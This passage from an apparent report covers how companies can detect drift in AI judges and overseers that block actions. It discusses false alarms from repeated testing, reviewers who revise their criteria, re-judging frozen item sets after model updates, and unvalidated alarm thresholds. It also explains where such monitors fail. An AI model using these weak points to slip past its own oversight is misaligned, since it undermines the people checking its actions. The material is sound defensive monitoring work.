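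Checking for a statistically significant change every day is much less reliable, because each check is another chance of a false alarm. In *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), a standard test repeated after every new score from an unchanged AI judge raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated runs. But a test that rarely raises false alarms may miss real but small changes. A cumulative-sum test kept false alarms to 8%, but detected a mild change of model in only 8% of runs on one dataset and 40% on another.

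### Reviewers who change the standard as they work

Reviewers sometimes drift because they have learned something. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners use a tool for building automatic checks of a language model's output. The model had to pick out the names of well-known people, companies and other entities from tweets, and the practitioners graded its answers so that the tool could choose checks that matched their grades.

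The participants' criteria changed as they graded. They added new criteria when they saw unexpected kinds of mistakes, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants began by failing any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more answers, both wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Another gave some answers a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier grades.

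The study was small and its sessions lasted 45 to 75 minutes, so it doesn't show how often experienced reviewers do this. But *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) later found the same pattern. Evaluators added criteria, often about formatting and readability, after seeing a model's answers. The researchers asked whether these additions improved the criteria or just reflected the particular answers people had seen. A company could find out by trying a new criterion on fresh cases before adopting it.

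*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a judge in regular use. Each week, people rated about 300 explanations of a service's recommendations, including some that the judge had rejected. During a large online trial, the judge stayed within the range of human disagreement on every measure, every week. But reviewers repeatedly found faults that the written criteria did not cover. The acceptable range also widened whenever people disagreed more. That is a fair way to assess the judge, but it makes drift harder to detect in those weeks.

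Forbidding reviewers to change their minds would therefore preserve bad criteria. The company should let them propose changes, adopt the changes on a fixed date and update the answers to the seeded items. It should then have people judge some of the same actions under both the old and new criteria, so that it doesn't mistake a change in the criteria for a change in the overseer.

### Rejudging a frozen set after a model update

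AI judges can change suddenly when a developer releases a new version, but researchers seldom check for this. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 49 studies of AI judges in healthcare and found none that tested whether the judge stayed stable over time.

The usual drift check has each new version of a model judge the same fixed set of items again. Zhang and Yang (2026) did this in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* with successive versions of three open models, which scored machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Gemma 4 seemed stricter than Gemma 3 on specially chosen proposals, but the difference was smaller on a wider set and could have been chance. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, though it wrote a different and specific explanation for each.

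If a new version is stricter or more lenient by about the same amount everywhere, the company can adjust its threshold. If it ranks items differently, no adjustment to the scores will restore the old order, so the company has to judge the items again or keep the old version. If it gives nearly everything the same score, the company should not use it.

The block rate can stay the same even when many verdicts change. Suppose an old and a new overseer each block 100 of 200 frozen actions, but the new one allows 20 that the old one blocked and blocks 20 that the old one allowed, so 40 verdicts have changed. The company should also run the old version twice, since models often give different answers to the same item. Zhang and Yang found that rankings changed even between two runs of one version, though less than between versions.

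A frozen set must be large and typical enough to reveal drift. In Zhang and Yang's comparison, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 put proposals on different sides of the cut-off for 12.5% of 48 test items, but for 33% of a wider set. In Li's simulations, the test detected a mild version change in only 4 of 60 runs with 50 frozen items, shown to the judge occasionally. With 200 items, shown four times as often, it detected the change in all 60 runs, or 50 of 60 on the second dataset.

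### Which part of the system changed?

If reviewers start to disagree with the overseer more often, the cause may be the overseer, the reviewers or the actions themselves. Frozen items can help separate these causes because their content never changes. If the current overseer judges them differently than before, it must have changed. The same is true of reviewers, provided they don't know the items are old.

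| What changed | Overseer on frozen items | Reviewers on frozen or seeded items | Disagreement on new actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overseer | Different | Same | Usually different |
| The reviewers | Same | Different | Usually different |
| The incoming actions | Same | Same | Different |

Exam bodies use this method to check human markers. They have current markers rescore papers from an earlier year and compare the two sets of marks (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022, *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*). Donoghue and colleagues warn that the usual statistics for this comparison assume the wrong kind of sampling. A company that selects old cases by their original verdicts would similarly need to weight the results.

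Suppose reviewers found 54% of sampled blocks wrong in March and 62% in June. The company mixes 200 of the March blocks into the June reviewers' work. The June reviewers call 20 blocks wrong that the March reviewers upheld, and uphold 8 that the March reviewers called wrong. On identical blocks, the share judged wrong has risen by six percentage points, give or take about five. So most of the eight-point increase probably comes from the reviewers, and the remaining two points could easily be chance.

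If the reviewers had not changed, the company could run the March version of the overseer on a sample of June's actions. If the March version blocked the same actions as the June version, a change in the actions would be the likely cause. The company can do this only if the developer still offers the March version.

More than one thing can change at once, and frozen items get out of date. An overseer can perform as well as ever on last year's actions but badly on actions that use a new tool. The company should add recent cases at regular intervals and keep the old ones long enough for the two sets to overlap.

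### Alarm levels that nobody has validated

Researchers have proposed several thresholds for when a company should act, but with little evidence that they are the right ones. Zhang and Yang would withhold a new judge if more than half its scores were identical, and adjust it if over 10% of items crossed the cut-off. They set these thresholds by convention after seeing some of their data, and describe them as a proposal. The thresholds gave sensible diagnoses for two later model changes, which is a very small test.

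Li and colleagues suggest an alarm when people override more than 15% of an AI judge's verdicts. In their bias tests, a judge would pass if its scores varied by less than 5% when the order or format of the material changed. They call such levels starting points, not validated standards. The override alarm could also fail to go off when human review stops working, because reviewers who stop paying attention override fewer verdicts.

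*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes a cumulative-sum chart of how often clinicians disagree with an AI judge. Such charts are already used to track clinical performance, but using them on AI judges is so far only a suggestion. The paper also sensibly cautions that a judge that blocks unsafe outputs is itself a safeguard, so a hospital should test its fallback before an alarm leads it to switch the judge off.

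The right level probably differs between tasks. A later edition of Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* argues that minimum standards for marking should depend on the subject and the type of assessment. A company could start by running its charts for a few months without acting on them, to learn how often they raise an alarm in ordinary conditions. It could then have a few volunteers deliberately judge copies of real cases too leniently for a week, and measure how long each chart takes to raise an alarm.
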